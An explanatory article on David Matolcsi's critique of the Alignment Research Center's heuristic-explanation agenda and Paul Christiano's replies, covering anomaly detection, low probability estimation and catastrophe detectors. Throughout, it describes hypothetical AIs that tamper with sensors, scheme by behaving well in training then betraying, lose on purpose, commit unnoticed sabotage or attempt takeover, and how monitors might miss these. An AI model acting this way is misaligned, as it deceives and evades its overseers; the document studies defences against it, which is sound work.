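# David Matolcsi's critique of the Alignment Research Center's work on heuristic explanations

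## What is ARC trying to build, and why does a former researcher doubt it?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded it in 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* entry. On his website, Christiano describes ARC's work as white-box analysis of neural networks, which uses a network's internal weights as well as its answers. The testing organisation METR began inside ARC as ARC Evals, according to METR's *Paul Christiano* page, but it is now separate and has no part in this dispute.

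The mathematician David Matolcsi was a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and then joined the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on AI models. In spring 2025 he published three posts on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, arguing that ARC's plan faces obstacles that, as far as he could tell, nobody at ARC knew how to overcome. The posts give his personal view, not the Office's.

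### The diamond in the vault

A thought experiment from ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) recurs throughout the debate. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners train it by rewarding it whenever a camera shows the diamond in place. The AI can earn the reward by keeping thieves out, or by letting the diamond be taken and putting a picture of it in front of the lens. The second method is an example of sensor tampering, which means making the measurements look good without making the outcome good. Because the footage is the same in both cases, no amount of human feedback on it can favour the honest method. An AI that can predict the effects of the trick presumably has some internal representation of the diamond being missing, and ELK is the problem of getting the AI to report such latent knowledge.

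Scheming raises the same difficulty. A scheming model behaves well during training and testing to pursue other goals later, so it can pass every test an honest model passes. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explained that a loss function (the score that training tries to lower) based on behaviour cannot tell the two apart on the training data, because an adversarial model can control its behaviour. The two models differ in why they produce their outputs, and ARC wants a formal account of those reasons that other programs can use.

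### The plan Matolcsi criticised

ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the work into three tasks. Researchers would have to formally define what an explanation is, find explanations specific enough to tell a real diamond from a picture of one, and check whether a particular behaviour happens because of a given explanation.

In Matolcsi's account of the plan, researchers would first design a loss function that measures the quality of an explanation. A developer would then train a model in the usual way, by making many small adjustments to its parameters, while a parallel process adjusted an explanation of the model to lower the explanation loss. For the sake of safety, the developer would give this process a fixed percentage of the model's training compute. No human would be expected to understand the resulting explanation, which would go straight into one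 of two automatic procedures.

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) flags cases where a model's output looks normal but arises for a different reason than usual. In the vault example, the explanation would cover why the camera shows the diamond when the diamond is really there. If the camera later shows a diamond and that explanation does not account for the image, the system raises an alarm.

Low probability estimation (LPE) is for behaviour too rare to show up in random samples. A scheming model might misbehave only on a signal that occurs once in a billion conversations, and a million test conversations would probably never reveal it. ARC hoped to work out the chance of such an event from the model's internals. That requires a definition of the event, so ARC often assumed it had a catastrophe detector, a reliable but slow program that classifies proposed actions as catastrophic or not.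 The detector might be a weaker, trusted model that reasons at great length about each action of a stronger one. It is assumed to be slow because a detector as fast as the model could simply block bad actions, leaving little to solve. With a slow detector, the task is to estimate how often it would flag an action as catastrophic if it could be run every time. ARC mostly treated the detector as a stepping stone and hoped to drop the assumption later.

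ARC's argument that the search for explanations could keep pace with training starts by comparing the size of the explanation with the size of the model. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. If an explanation of its behaviour needs no more than that, a blind search should find the explanation about as fast as a blind search finds the model. For a search that improves a model by trial changes, the argument has to hold at every step, so each change to the model must require no larger a change to the explanation. ARC thought it plausible that the argument extends to gradient descent, the method developers use in practice.

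ARC also supplied a counterexample to the simplest version. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and its description takes perhaps 200 bits. Yet a regularity in how the cells behave may depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells, so the explanation can be longer than the game's description. ARC responded by counting the compute needed to run the system as well as the length of its description. If a pattern turns up often enough in random starting grids to matter, a search that uses as much compute as the simulation should find it too. This remained a conjecture, and ARC called finding explanations the plan's main technical risk.

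### What a heuristic explanation looks like

ARC wants to build heuristic explanations, which are formal but unproved accounts of why a mathematical or computational fact holds. The standard example involves the twin prime conjecture, which is that infinitely many pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, differ by exactly 2. The conjecture has no proof, and *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* (Song and Yue, 2026) still treated it as open in September 2026. Mathematicians believe it anyway, largely because of a short calculation.

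Near a large number n, about one number in log n is prime. If each number were prime independently with that probability, n and n + 2 would both be prime with probability about 1/(log n)². The sum of these probabilities over all n grows without limit, so there should be infinitely many such pairs. This estimate needs correcting because n and n + 2 are related. If n is odd, so is n + 2, which doubles the probability. Divisibility by 3 lowers it. Two independent numbers would both not be divisible by 3 with probability 4/9, but for n and n + 2 the probability is 1/3, which gives a correction of 3/4. Multiplying the corrections for every prime gives a factor of about 1.32. The corrected sum predicts roughly 8,250 twin prime pairs below one million, and the true count is 8,169.

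This reasoning explains the fact well enough to predict a number, though it doesn't prove anything, and anyone who notices a new relationship can use it to improve the prediction. ARC wanted this kind of explanation for neural networks. It pictured an estimator, G(X | π), that takes a quantity X and an argument π and returns an estimate of X. For twin primes, X is the number of pairs below one million and π is the list of corrections. For a neural network, X might be how often the camera shows a diamond, and π would be an enormous machine-found account of how the network works.

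### The no-coincidence principle and its awkward case

ARC is confident that such arguments exist because of the no-coincidence principle, a name Christiano credits to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In ARC's version, every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact. A trained network is a mathematical object, and a full statement about its behaviour has to include its weights, so the explanation should be roughly as large as the network, as the argument about parallel search requires.

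Matolcsi finds the principle dubious, though "somewhat plausibly true". One of his doubts is that nobody has built a formal language for heuristic arguments like the one for proofs, although mathematicians have long used such arguments. He thought ARC's main attempt, the paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, had not got far, and ARC had since given the general project lower priority to concentrate on neural networks. Without a formal language, there is also no agreed measure of an explanation's length. Matolcsi was unsure, for instance, whether the simplest explanation of the Basel problem's answer (that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6) is as simple as the equation.

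His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Apart from sizes 1 and 2, the size must be a multiple of 4, and the conjecture is that every multiple of 4 is possible. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but people at ARC could find no simple argument for it. The kind of reasoning used for twin primes even suggests the conjecture is false. There are 2^(n²) ways to fill an n-by-n grid with signs, but about n²/2 pairs of rows must each agree in exactly half their positions. For random signs, the chance of that is only about 0.8/√n per pair. By this estimate, the expected number of Hadamard matrices falls towards zero for large n, and the obvious correction for divisibility by 4 does not change that.

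The conjecture was still open in October 2026, when *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field. In August, Levent Alpöge and two collaborators had announced matrices for the twelve sizes below 2000 for which none were known, including 668, the smallest open case for about twenty years. They published the matrices but not the method that produced them. Ninety-five sizes up to 10,000 remain open, starting with 2396. Egan and colleagues count another 29 sizes in that range for which the only known examples come from computer searches and belong to none of the general families. It is still not known whether the conjecture holds for even one infinite arithmetic progression of sizes.

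So there is more evidence that the conjecture is true, but still no simple explanation of why. Matolcsi objected that ARC must believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found, and the 2026 results make the first option harder to defend. This does limited damage to ARC's plan, because ARC needs explanations for trained networks, and an unexplained fact about sign matrices does not show that those explanations are missing. It does weaken the argument that networks must have short explanations because everything in mathematics does.

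### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and restated its plan. ARC would find mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and use those predictions to define a better loss function. Christiano bases this plan on two bets.

The first bet is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. His examples include simulated billiard balls that drift to one side of the table, and a search algorithm that works 99% of the time when someone expected it to work 1% of the time. Such results surprise people at first, but he writes that mathematicians and physicists have eventually understood essentially all of them well enough for their analysis to roughly match the experiment. He thinks a language model with trillions of parameters differs from these systems only in size, and considers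 the bet "very likely to be true".

The second bet is that finding the explanations is tractable, meaning that explaining a phenomenon should not be much harder than discovering it. Mathematicians discovered and explained their phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complex ones, and ARC hopes that it can explain them too. Christiano puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50". He also told a commenter that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

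ARC had identified this weak point in its earlier post, and much of Matolcsi's criticism also concerns it. He compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic. One team was studying tiny networks, which he likened to laying bricks in Liverpool, while another was discussing how to use explanations whose form nobody knew, which he likened to planning the road in New York.

### How likely is success?

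Matolcsi gives the ambitious plan about a 0% chance of ever producing a principled, scalable solution to a significant part of the alignment problem, though he allows that the work might yield some useful technique along the way. He also admits that the estimate is tied to his decision to leave ARC, since the stakes are so high that anything above roughly zero would have obliged him to stay. The estimate is better read as his judgment that he could see no route to a solution than as a calibrated forecast.

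Matolcsi reports that his former colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance, and he agrees that such odds would make the work clearly worthwhile. In 2026, Christiano put the chance at about 10%, but for a more precisely specified target. To meet it, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and produce estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling cannot, all before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Because Christiano's estimate includes that deadline, it does not show that ARC has lost confidence since 2025.

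Christiano presents the work as a backup. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover only slightly, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

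### How far to trust the critic

Matolcsi warns readers that he may have misunderstood the plan. Soon after joining ARC, he volunteered to write up its research for the public, but he kept putting it off because he could not describe the agenda in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, the colleagues who had the most complete picture of it. When he writes that ARC has no answer to a problem, someone there may have one that he did not understand.

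He was blunter in a separate post, Matolcsi (2025), *If you don’t believe in your work, consider looking for other options*. He had been very sceptical from the beginning, he wrote, and had stayed too long, partly from fear of finding no other work in AI safety. He listed three points at which his attempts to explain the research to friends broke down, usually within minutes:

- For LPE, ARC wanted to estimate probabilities only as well as the model itself "knows" them. He could not say what that means.
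- For MAD, explanations were supposed to carry over when the AI delegates a task, for example to a robot it has built. He could not say what that means either.
- He could not say what it takes for an argument to explain a behaviour, or even what kind of formal object a heuristic argument is.

Matolcsi had spent most of his time at ARC asking Christiano and Xu versions of these questions. Their answers sounded convincing when he heard them, but he could never reproduce them afterwards. He concluded that either the research direction was fundamentally unsound or he was still missing some of the basics.

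A colleague disagreed with that wording, replying that if Matolcsi was missing something, it was "some of the finer details." The colleague took no position on whether any of his objections was fatal, but said they sat several layers deep in the argument and that one would have to go into those details to find out. Matolcsi answered that questions an outsider reaches in five minutes are not fine details. He has a strong case on the third question. ARC used the estimator G(X | π) to specify what an explanation is for, but it had no general definition of what π should contain, and the rest of the plan depends on one.

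ARC supported Matolcsi in writing the posts, and he describes his colleagues as kind and receptive to his doubts. ARC announced the posts on its blog as "useful to readers" who wanted to understand the objections, and advised them to start with the first section of its own overview of the research.

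## Which facts about a neural network need explaining?

ARC's plan assumed that everything a neural network does has an adequate explanation. Matolcsi's first post points out that this can't be quite right. If someone types "Barack" into GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, the model continues with "Obama". A full explanation would include the 2008 election, the politics that led up to it and eventually the whole history of the world, but GPT-2 contains only the association between the two words. This association is an empirical regularity, meaning a pattern the model learned from its data that has no further explanation inside the model.

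So an explanation has to take some facts as given, but it is hard to decide which ones. Suppose a model behaves nicely in every test where the prompt asks it to. Someone could call that an empirical regularity too and take it as given. The explanation would then be useless for safety, because a scheming model would also behave nicely in those tests. ARC needed a principled way to separate facts that can be taken as given, like "Obama follows Barack", from facts that need explaining, like "the model behaves nicely when asked", and Matolcsi did not think it had one.

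Matolcsi feared this problem more than any other. In discussions at ARC, people often said they would deal with the hardest questions after solving empirical regularities. He came to suspect that this was the central question of the agenda, and that the team was avoiding it because they had no idea how to make progress on it. An overview that ARC published before his posts openly lists empirical regularities as an unsolved subproblem. It also counts some patterns in fully defined systems as regularities, such as the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess.

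### Spending a limited budget on the right facts

ARC planned to use a loss function for explanations that reflected how important each thing was to explain, without drawing a sharp line between what needed explaining and what didn't. The search would then find the easiest and most important parts first. ARC hoped that by the time the fixed compute budget ran out, the explanation would cover everything that could hide deception. Deciding where to use that compute is called capacity allocation, and ARC thought it necessary because explaining every aspect of a model's behaviour well would probably be too hard.

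For this to work, the formal language of explanations would have to treat "Obama follows Barack" almost as an axiom, so that the search gains nothing by explaining it further. The claim that the AI behaves nicely in tests would have to break up easily into smaller claims, for example that the AI wants power and that pretending to be nice is a good way to get it. If the AI does reason like that, the search should get a better score for finding this. Matolcsi knew of no good plan for building such a language. ARC was then working on activation models, which are probability distributions over a network's internal activations, and he could not see how to get from those to the language needed.

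His main example is a model that has learned that apples fall down and that the Moon orbits the Earth. It uses both facts in its decisions but has no theory that connects them. By most intuitive standards, an explanation of the model would be better if it derived both facts from gravity. A loss function that rewards such connections could therefore lead the search for explanations to use its compute rederiving Newton's physics, which the model never learned. There is no limit to how many such connections the search could pursue. It could need far more compute than training the model did, and it might run out before it reached anything related to deception.

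Matolcsi doubted that anyone could cleanly separate a model's thinking from its beliefs about the world and explain only the thinking. Some of those beliefs also matter for safety. For instance, to estimate how often a model will meet a signal to start a coup, ARC would need to understand what the model expects to see once it is in use. A model's thinking, like human psychology, also has many causes that the model doesn't know about, and a researcher looking for explanations could get sidetracked by those as easily as by physics.

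Matolcsi concluded that the loss function would probably have to reward explaining only those facts that the AI itself understands. He worried that this meant thinking of the AI too much like a person. ARC's experiments at the time used tiny networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list, and it makes no sense to ask what such a network understands. ARC had also considered using a catastrophe detector to direct the search, but had no method for this.

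### Outside tools and pre-training

Some of an AI's behaviour depends on things outside it. If it solves problems by running code in a Python interpreter, its success rate depends partly on the interpreter working. If it searches the web, an explanation of its behaviour has to involve what is on the web, and if it talks to people, the explanation has to involve something about human nature. Nobody can extract all of that from the model's weights. ARC concluded that the explanation should "know as much as the model knows" about such things, which would still be enough to catch sensor tampering or scheming.

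Matolcsi never understood what this standard meant. ARC wanted to explain a real fact, such as the AI's high accuracy on a set of problems. An explanation limited to the AI's own beliefs seems instead to explain why the AI expects to be accurate. As he understood it, ARC agreed that the AI's expectations were the wrong thing to explain, but he could not see how to reconcile that with the standard.

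Building the explanation in parallel with training means starting with pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text. When Matolcsi wrote, this probably still took most of the compute. There is no diamond or vault at that stage, so ARC's answer was to explain why the model predicts text well. That explanation would have to be general enough for developers to turn it quickly into an explanation of any particular behaviour they cared about later. Matolcsi accepted that this was possible in theory, because pre-training produces general abilities that a little further training can direct to specific tasks, but he still found the prospect daunting. Also, if a company keeps building on a base model from 2024, ARC can't go back and watch that model being trained. He thought ARC's position was that this could be fatal, and that ARC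 might have to ask the company to start again from scratch.

ARC's current plan depends at least as much on watching training. In a 2026 overview for ARC, one of its researchers explains that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond its output for each input. If a network's workings could be hidden in its weights this way, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to record each new piece of structure as training adds it. A company that reuses an old base model would not have this record.

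### Three exchanges in 2025

One commenter thought Matolcsi was asking for something that ordinary training already does. A language model doesn't have enough parameters to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, so it somehow compresses such facts into something more general, while it memorises that "Obama" follows "Barack". Gradient descent makes these trade-offs as it lowers the loss, without an engineer specifying how to treat each fact. If ARC could find a loss function for explanations that ran parallel to training, the explanation would take as given only what the model takes as given. A scheming model has reasons for deceiving people, so the explanation would have to include those reasons.

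Matolcsi replied that he was still not convinced. He thought of deep learning as roughly a preference for simple models combined with learning from evidence, so he was "not very surprised" that training finds a useful model of the world. But a preference for simplicity doesn't necessarily rule out scheming. ARC needed a search that would reliably explain scheming without explaining any of the other facts that don't affect performance, even though explaining scheming doesn't improve the model's performance or make the explanation simpler. The commenter had a good argument that some process can allocate capacity sensibly, but didn't show that the same process would allocate any to explaining scheming, which is what matters for safety.

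Another commenter asked whether ARC could restrict itself to questions with a complete formal definition. Matolcsi agreed that this was part of the appeal of catastrophe detectors. One neural network could generate inputs from random numbers, the AI could respond to them, and a second network could judge whether each response was catastrophic. How often the second network judges a response catastrophic is a purely mathematical question. He doubted that this would help much, because it leaves out AIs that search the web or talk to people, and it provides no target for the explanation during pre-training. The network that generates the inputs also learned from real data, so a search for explanations might waste effort explaining why that network produces its inputs.

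The commenter accepted most of this but questioned the last point, arguing that if explaining a model adds little to the work of training it, developers could explain the input generator while they train it. Matolcsi agreed that this objection was not really separate from the one about pre-training. His main point was that formal inputs only move the problem elsewhere, because at some stage a network has to learn from real data, and someone has to explain what it learned.

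In the most important exchange, an ARC researcher argued that the best case for the work rested on a narrower goal than the one Matolcsi was attacking. If ARC could develop a formal framework for heuristic arguments that applied convincingly to neural networks, the researcher thought, the framework would very likely be useful for something, as would a complete understanding of networks reached by other means. MAD and LPE would then be test cases that ARC could revise. The researcher's biggest worries about the full plan were false alarms in MAD, tiny estimates getting "lost in the noise" in LPE, and "the whole minefield of empirical regularities".

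Matolcsi thought the narrower goal would run into the same problems. He suspected that even a method for small networks doing simple algorithmic tasks would have to deal with regularities if it was meant to work on many different networks. Explaining such networks one at a time might avoid this, but that did not excite him much. He asked for an example of a worthwhile goal that avoided regularities.

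After talking to colleagues, the researcher conceded Matolcsi's point that any realistic application to alignment has to deal with empirical regularities, if only because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. The one possible exception they had found was LPE with formally defined inputs and a formally defined catastrophe, but they did not find it compelling and weren't sure it would avoid regularities. It was still an open question whether ARC could solve the problem. The researcher still wanted to work out heuristic explanations first, expecting the problem of regularities to become more concrete afterwards, but now thought it worth working on both in parallel to some extent.

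### Christiano's answer

Christiano replied to the post in 2026, after returning to ARC. He thought ARC's answers had become much clearer and bolder, though he did not know whether Matolcsi would find them more comforting. The biggest change concerns fully defined systems like chess. In 2025 ARC had imagined treating "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact. Christiano now considers that a dangerous precedent, because anyone who accepts it has little reason not to accept "the model tells the truth" as a brute fact too. ARC now holds that it has to explain everything in a purely computational system, and that only data from an unknown source can contain empirical regularities.

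If a chess model is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen, ARC should be able to work out that number from the rules of chess and the workings of the players, more accurately than by playing many games and counting the results. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano added that this means understanding both players, and that he expects a chess network to be as hard to explain as a language model, apart from the problem of unknown inputs. The new position has the advantage that failure would be visible, because ARC could no longer say that whatever it couldn't explain about a chess network was a regularity.

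It also changes what an explanation is. Christiano replaces the earlier estimator, G(X | π), with a family of estimators, G_m(X | π), where m is the compute available for estimating X. If X comes from a random system, such as a network with random weights, the estimate should be accurate even when π is empty. When the system has structure, as a trained network does, π has to describe that structure. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single π of about a trillion parameters that would make it possible to answer typical questions about the network using G_m. Answering a very specific question, one that takes n bits to state, might require another n bits of advice.

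An example from number theory shows the different roles of π and m. In its 2026 overview, ARC considers whether numbers up to 2³⁰ tend to have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 for even and −1 for odd, and X is the average score. With no further information, a reasonable first estimate is 0. The estimator can use its compute to check m of the numbers. If it assumes that the scores are unrelated, each check moves the estimate by only 1/2³⁰, because it gives no information about the other scores. These scores are unstructured detail, and more compute just lets the estimator check more of them. If the scores leaned one way for some hidden reason, the estimate could be badly wrong, and that reason is the kind of thing that belongs in π.

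Christiano hopes this will avoid the need for capacity allocation. The search in the old plan had to choose which of endlessly many facts to explain, whereas π in the new plan is learned during training to account for all the structure the model has learned, whatever questions people ask later. G_m handles the endless unimportant details when it has more compute. This also gives Christiano an answer to Matolcsi's point about scheming. If a model has learned to scheme, the machinery for scheming is part of its structure, so π must describe it whether or not doing so improves the model's performance.

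The answer depends on a clear distinction between structure and detail, which ARC does not yet have. Its best guess at how to draw one comes from the theory of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. By that measure a random string is very complex, although there is nothing in it to understand. A related measure, sophistication, is the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. A random string has very low sophistication because it is typical of the set of all strings of its length, which a short program can describe. Similarly, π might describe a family of networks in which the trained network looks typical, and G_m would then treat the trained network as a random member of that family.

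ARC applies this to AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero had no training data, so under the new rule ARC would have to explain the whole network. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the network, and a short program can contain all three. But running that program means repeating the training, so a useful π might also need longer programs that run faster. The researcher calls these ideas half-baked, because ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type, and writes that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

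### Choosing facts about the data

Real models learn from data, so ARC still has to take some facts as given. Christiano wants to learn facts about the training data and then, assuming those facts, explain the network's behaviour from its weights. He thinks this requires only a preference for simple facts, not a line between facts that need explaining and facts that don't. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of a model, while "This model always behaves nicely when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself. No sensible learning method would adopt the hypothesis that the data came from a process that threw out every example on which the model would have behaved badly, though this is possible in principle. ARC would instead look for a huge collection of simple facts that together account for the model's performance.

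If someone picks a function at random and trains a model on its inputs and outputs, the data has no description shorter than the function itself. Christiano answers that a model has to do interesting internal work, such as planning, before it can be misaligned, and that this work can be explained separately from the data.

ARC is willing to learn about data from samples, though it does not trust samples of a model's behaviour. Analysing weights cannot reveal how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, so those frequencies have to be estimated from samples. ARC justifies the difference by saying that gradient descent has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the natural world in that way. The overview makes an exception for deliberately poisoned data. Text written by other AI models is another awkward case, because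 training has optimised those models too and new models learn from a growing share of such text.

Learning about the data can also make estimates more efficient. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread but an unknown average, and we want to estimate a function's average output. One method is to run the function on T samples and average the results. ARC would instead use the samples to estimate the average input, then calculate the function's average output over the whole curve. If the function squares its input and the true mean and variance are both 1, the expected squared error is 6/T for plain averaging and about 4/T for ARC's method. The gain depends on knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve, and no such simple assumption is available for real text. ARC has spent very little time on these problems.

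The same approach covers outside tools. Christiano agrees that the target is the AI's real accuracy, so the explanation has to include facts about the world, such as that a calculator gives correct answers. ARC would represent those facts with a model trained to predict the quantities the explanation needs. Here, he says, "we do face a capacity allocation question" about which facts to learn. ARC would like to learn roughly the facts that the AI learned. Since the AI learned by lowering its loss, he expects that learning everything needed to predict that loss would capture at least everything the AI could have learned.

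So the capacity allocation problem now concerns facts about the data, where it is less dangerous. Christiano did not return to the apples and the Moon, but both are facts of this kind. A preference for simple facts still favours finding gravity, as Matolcsi feared, but the search doesn't have to find it, because π can be as large as the model and so has room for whatever separate facts the model stored. The commenter's 2025 argument that ordinary training is good at choosing which facts about the world to learn also works better here. Matolcsi had objected that ordinary training gives no reason to explain scheming, but the new plan deals with scheming elsewhere. His worry about the resources required remains, since learning "at least" what the AI knows sets no upper limit on how much more ARC might learn, or on the resources that would take.

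The larger drawback is that ARC now has to explain all the structure in a trained network. Christiano says that the changes make the agenda "look a lot more ambitious" and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps, while making the later steps more plausible. ARC also still has to separate what a model has learned about the world from the machinery that uses it, which remains "real work" because a trained network stores both in the same weights. ARC is leaving that until it can explain networks in purely computational settings, and Christiano expects that if the plan fails, it will probably fail in those settings too. He denies that this is a "shell game", and the order is reasonable if chess networks are as hard to explain as he thinks, but it means that nobody has yet tried the new answer on a model that learned from real data. Matolcsi thanked him for the update but said he was no longer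 "in the loop enough" to engage with it.

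## Could explanations reveal an AI that only appears to behave well?

ARC's main proposal for catching sensor tampering was mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which raises an alarm when the usual explanation of a behaviour does not cover a new case. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes how MAD would work for the diamond in the vault.

Developers would collect many cases in which the cameras show the diamond, confirming each time that it was really there. They would find an explanation, π, of why the AI predicts that picture. The picture is a very specific pattern, because millions of pixels have to look like a diamond, the cameras have to agree, and the diamond has to stay the same from frame to frame. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms.

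Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames. The footage looks the same, but only because the thief copied the diamond, so π no longer applies and the system raises an alarm. ARC thought it might be impossible to steal the diamond and have the footage still show a diamond for the normal reason. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas MAD looks for inputs that the network handles in an unusual way.

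A real explanation would have many parts, and the trusted data might include some tampering. ARC therefore suggested choosing a small number ε, larger than the share of trusted cases that could involve tampering. The system would consider every subset of π's parts that still explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour, and raise an alarm if any of these subsets fails to explain the new case.

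For example, suppose the diamond stayed on camera in 70% of the trusted cases because nobody came, in 29.9% because the lock held, and in 0.1% because of unnoticed tampering. If ε is 0.5%, the system can leave out tampering and still explain enough, so it flags any new case of tampering. It has to include the lock, so it accepts a new case where the lock holds. But an honest defence responsible for only 0.2% of the trusted cases would also set off an alarm. ARC considered such false alarms mild and manageable.

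### Checking a fast model against a slow one

What counts as an anomaly is often unclear, so ARC often worked on an easier case, safe distillation. A trusted model, T, solves problems slowly, using long chains of written reasoning. Developers train a much faster model, U, to give the same answers, but U may be a schemer that will betray them once it is in use. The task is to detect when U's answer differs from the one T would give, without taking longer than U does. In its 2024 overview, ARC described safe distillation as a variant of MAD for cases where developers have a formal specification of what they want to elicit, which T provides here.

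Matolcsi accepted that this could be possible in principle. U learned to solve the same problems as T, so the right parts of U should be enough to predict T's answer, even when U's own answer would be different. But he couldn't see how to use T to find those parts. The vague idea, as he understood it, was to match parts of U with parts of T that do the same job.

His counterexample comes from chess. Suppose T is minimax, an exhaustive search that follows every possible continuation to the end of the game, and U is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move. But minimax takes exponential time and computes only continuations and their results, so no part of it corresponds to, say, a feature in U that represents an exposed king. Matching parts of T to parts of U therefore could not explain why the two agree, or reveal when U is losing on purpose.

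He thought more realistic cases were just as hopeless. U might answer in a single pass through its network while T writes out pages of reasoning. If both can search the web or consult people, their agreement also depends on empirical regularities in what they find.

Matolcsi concluded that a slow catastrophe detector wouldn't help much either. When a question has only one safe answer, the detector can run T and compare its answer with U's, so safe distillation is a special case of using such a detector. ARC hoped to work backwards from the detector's output to the parts of U that mattered. Matolcsi thought this already required explaining why U and T usually agree, which is the problem the detector was supposed to make easier. The detector makes the question precise, but ARC would still have to find anomalies by comparing new cases with examples. He found this unfortunate because so much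 of ARC's theoretical work relied on a catastrophe detector.

In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gave a more recent account of chess that doesn't involve matching parts. He explained that ARC's methods would never report that a network is "not trying" to win, but their estimate of its chance of winning would be lower in games where it wasn't trying, because a full explanation has to include whatever makes trying lead to wins. This avoids the problem in the minimax example, if ARC can build the estimator.

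### Harmless surprises and familiar betrayals

Without a trusted model to define the right answer, MAD can rely only on examples. Matolcsi imagined a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the trusted data. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the nanobots carrying the diamond, so the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. The cameras show a diamond because it is still there, but the AI kept it there in a completely new way. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any rule would flag tampering and still accept this defence.

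ARC had described the same problem in 2022. If the trusted data contains no attempts to steal the diamond, a clever defence is as new as tampering, and MAD might flag both. Matolcsi's colleagues agreed that there would be false alarms, but expected them only in outlandish situations. Matolcsi expected a false alarm whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. He wasn't sure the disagreement meant anything, since nobody had an algorithm that could settle it.

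False alarms matter more in some uses than in others. ARC suggested that flagging unfamiliar situations for people to review may be enough to catch scheming. That isn't enough for an AI that has to defend the vault against new kinds of attack.

Matolcsi also worried that a definition of "the usual reason" broad enough to avoid false alarms might count a schemer's betrayal as usual too. The schemer behaved well in training because that was the best way to gain power at the time, and it betrays people later for the same reason.

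ARC's 2022 proposal contains a partial answer. It describes a hypothetical AI that predicts videos but wants to maximise the number of paperclips. During training, its answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it later gives false answers to help a robot rebellion, its strategy has changed, and MAD could look for that change. This is a reasonable distinction, but it only works if the decision was fixed throughout training. Matolcsi pointed out that a schemer might already have been committing small acts of sabotage that nobody noticed. Under ARC's rule, MAD could still leave these out if they made up less than ε of the trusted behaviour, but developers can't easily establish an upper limit on how much sabotage they have missed.

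In 2026, Christiano described a test in which developers would use the estimator to estimate how likely it is that investigating an incident would turn up something terrible. The test doesn't depend on what is usual, and he expects the estimate to spike when a model starts trying to take over. The nanobot defence should pass because investigators would find the diamond in the vault, while a betrayal should fail no matter how long the AI has had the motive.

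The test fails if the AI takes over so thoroughly that an investigation would find nothing wrong. Christiano suggests asking about a hypothetical investigation, conducted with every AI shut down and at the moment when it would be most damning. He thinks being able to answer such questions would achieve most of what ARC wants, but is "still far from bulletproof". At some point ARC has to refer to the diamond itself and not just to evidence of it. He would like to define the diamond's presence as whatever causes certain patterns in people's observations, but admits this idea is far from complete.

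MAD is now an optional part of ARC's plan. According to ARC's 2026 overview, nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The researcher who wrote the overview "can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work", though many colleagues remain optimistic. Similarly, Matolcsi was less worried by any one of his objections than by nobody knowing what the algorithms would look like.

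### Removing half of a plan

ARC's proposed remedy for false alarms relies on sensor tampering being fragile. If someone carries out only half of a plan to fake the evidence, the sensor readings will be inconsistent with each other, whereas half of an honest plan may fail to protect the diamond but will still produce consistent camera footage of whether it is there.

In a hypothetical example, a robber is on the way to steal a diamond from a vault with two cameras. One AI plans to lock two doors, either of which would stop the robber. Another plans to fake the picture on each camera and let the robber take the diamond.

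| Actions kept | Honest plan: lock door 1, lock door 2 | Tampering plan: fake camera 1, fake camera 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both cameras show the diamond | Both cameras show the diamond |
| Only the first | Both cameras show the diamond | Camera 1 shows the diamond, camera 2 an empty vault |
| Only the second | Both cameras show the diamond | Camera 1 shows an empty vault, camera 2 the diamond |
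| Neither | Both cameras show an empty vault | Both cameras show an empty vault |

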